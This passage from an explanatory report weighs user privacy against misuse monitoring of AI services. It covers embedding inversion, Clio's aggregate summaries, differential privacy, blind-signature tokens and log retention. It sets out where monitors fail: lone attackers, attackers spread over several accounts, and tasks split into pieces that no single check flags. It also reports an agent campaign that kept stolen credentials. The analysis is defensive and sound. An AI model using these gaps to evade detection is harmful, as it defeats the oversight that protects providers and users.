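Embeddings preserve much more of what the monitor needs, since they let it match requests by meaning. But a stolen embedding can reveal the original text, even though it looks like an anonymous list of numbers. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes software that guesses the text, computes the embedding of its guess, compares that with the stolen embedding, and repeatedly corrects the guess. The software exactly recovered 92% of 32-token passages, which are long enough to hold a typical request to an email agent. It also recovered patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes.

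Longer passages were much harder to recover word for word. The attack also needs access to the encoder that made the embeddings, but keeping the encoder secret only partly protects the text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to translate embeddings from an unknown encoder into those of a known one, and to infer sensitive facts about the documents. Morris and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to embeddings made text much harder to recover and hardly affected search, but they didn't test whether a monitor could still tell attackers from honest users. A company should protect stored embeddings as carefully as the original text.

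#### Summaries of many users

Anthropic's Clio keeps descriptions of groups instead of individuals (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A language model first summarises each conversation, instructed to leave out private details. The system groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Clio then discards groups with too few accounts or conversations and checks the remaining descriptions for private information. On 19,476 synthetic conversations, it reconstructed the true categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

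Clio has helped to find coordinated misuse, such as a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce search-engine spam, although no single conversation looked like a violation. But to ban those accounts, investigators have to trace the group back to its members, which removes their anonymity. Because Clio discards small groups, its summaries also can't reveal an attacker who works alone.

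Clio's protection relies on models following instructions to omit private details. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) replaces this with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the output. If the guarantee covers everything from one account, then for any possible output,

P(output with the account's data) ≤ e^*ε* × P(output without it),

where a smaller *ε* means stronger privacy. (Many systems, including Urania, also allow a tiny probability of exceeding this limit.)

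This also limits how well a monitor can detect one attacker. Suppose an alarm has a 1% chance of going off without the attacker's data. With *ε* = 1, adding his data can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. If he uses four accounts, the limit rises to e⁴ × 1%, or 55%, and with five accounts it no longer restricts detection. So private summaries can reveal campaigns with hundreds of accounts, but they can't reliably catch the outsider who sends the company one email a week.

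#### Anonymous credentials

A provider can also limit each customer's attempts without recording who made them. It gives each verified customer a fixed number of digital tokens per day, and each session uses one. A technique called a blind signature prevents the provider from linking a token to the customer who received it. In David Chaum's classic version, *n* and *e* are public numbers, *d* is the provider's secret, and all calculations keep only the remainder after division by *n*.

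1. The customer's software picks a token *m* and a random number *r*, and sends *m* × *r*^*e*.
2. The provider checks her allowance and raises this number to the power *d*, which gives *m*^*d* × *r*.
3. Her software divides by *r*. It now has *m*^*d*, the provider's signature on a token the provider has never seen.
4. To start a session, she presents *m* and *m*^*d*. The provider checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has already used the token.

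With toy numbers *n* = 33, *e* = 3, *d* = 7, *m* = 5 and *r* = 2, her software sends 7, gets back 28 and divides by 2 to get 14. The signature is valid because 14³ is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, the original token, when divided by 33. The provider can't connect the 7 it signed with the 5 she later presents, because other tokens could have produced 7. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

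The tokens cap the number of attempts, but they don't let suspicion build up over several sessions. Anonymous credit tokens, a newer design that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare describes in *Anonymous credentials* (2025), could partly fix this. A customer holds a balance hidden from the provider, which can refund what she spends. A monitor could refund the credit spent on each clean session and withhold the refund after a refusal. Someone who started with ten credits would run out after ten refusals, but the provider would never learn that all ten came from the same person. This would limit an attacker as much as closing his account at the tenth refusal, as long as he couldn't get a second balance.

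An honest user would also lose credits to false alarms, and she couldn't appeal without revealing which sessions were hers. The method adds little privacy for employees using the company's email agent, because their emails identify them. It suits a public chatbot better, though people often mention their names there or connect from a recognisable network address.

### The dispute over how long to keep records

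Security teams want to keep records because they often don't know what to look for until later. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, and that stolen customer credentials are hard to detect without a record of normal behaviour. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report supports this by describing an attack on about 50 organisations, in which one agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

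Business customers mostly object to who holds the records. According to Anthropic, the enterprises it consulted generally understood why monitoring needs stored data, and many already monitor their own staff. But banks and law firms have strict rules about who may see certain information, and if another company stores it, they have to update contracts and notify clients. Keeping the logs in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys solves much of the problem.

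An employee still has a privacy problem when her employer holds the records and the keys. Privacy advocates therefore object to the records themselves, whoever keeps them. They also object to vague rules about who gets flagged, since a flag can extend storage from 30 days to two years. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* criticizes both companies for not disclosing their criteria for unsafe use, and argues that sensitive work needs a service whose provider can't access the data. A monitor run by such a provider couldn't compare the text of different sessions.

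The company has good reason to keep flagged requests for longer and delete the rest quickly, because it needs only the flagged ones against the patient attacker in the retention table. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, a year's store holds about 29,000 harmless requests instead of 2.9 million, and the attacker's chance of success is still only 4%.

This doesn't work against decomposition, because the monitor may flag none of the pieces. Only a store of ordinary requests could connect them later. But if the attacker spreads the pieces over accounts that nobody can link, the proof by Sun and colleagues shows that even a complete store may not help. The case for keeping everyone's requests is therefore strongest against attackers who split up their tasks but leave a trace that connects the pieces, such as a shared payment card or a reused prompt. Anthropic has reported campaigns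 by such attackers. Neither company's announcement of its new system includes how many attacks stored records caught that checks on single requests had missed, so customers can't yet weigh that benefit against the privacy they give up.
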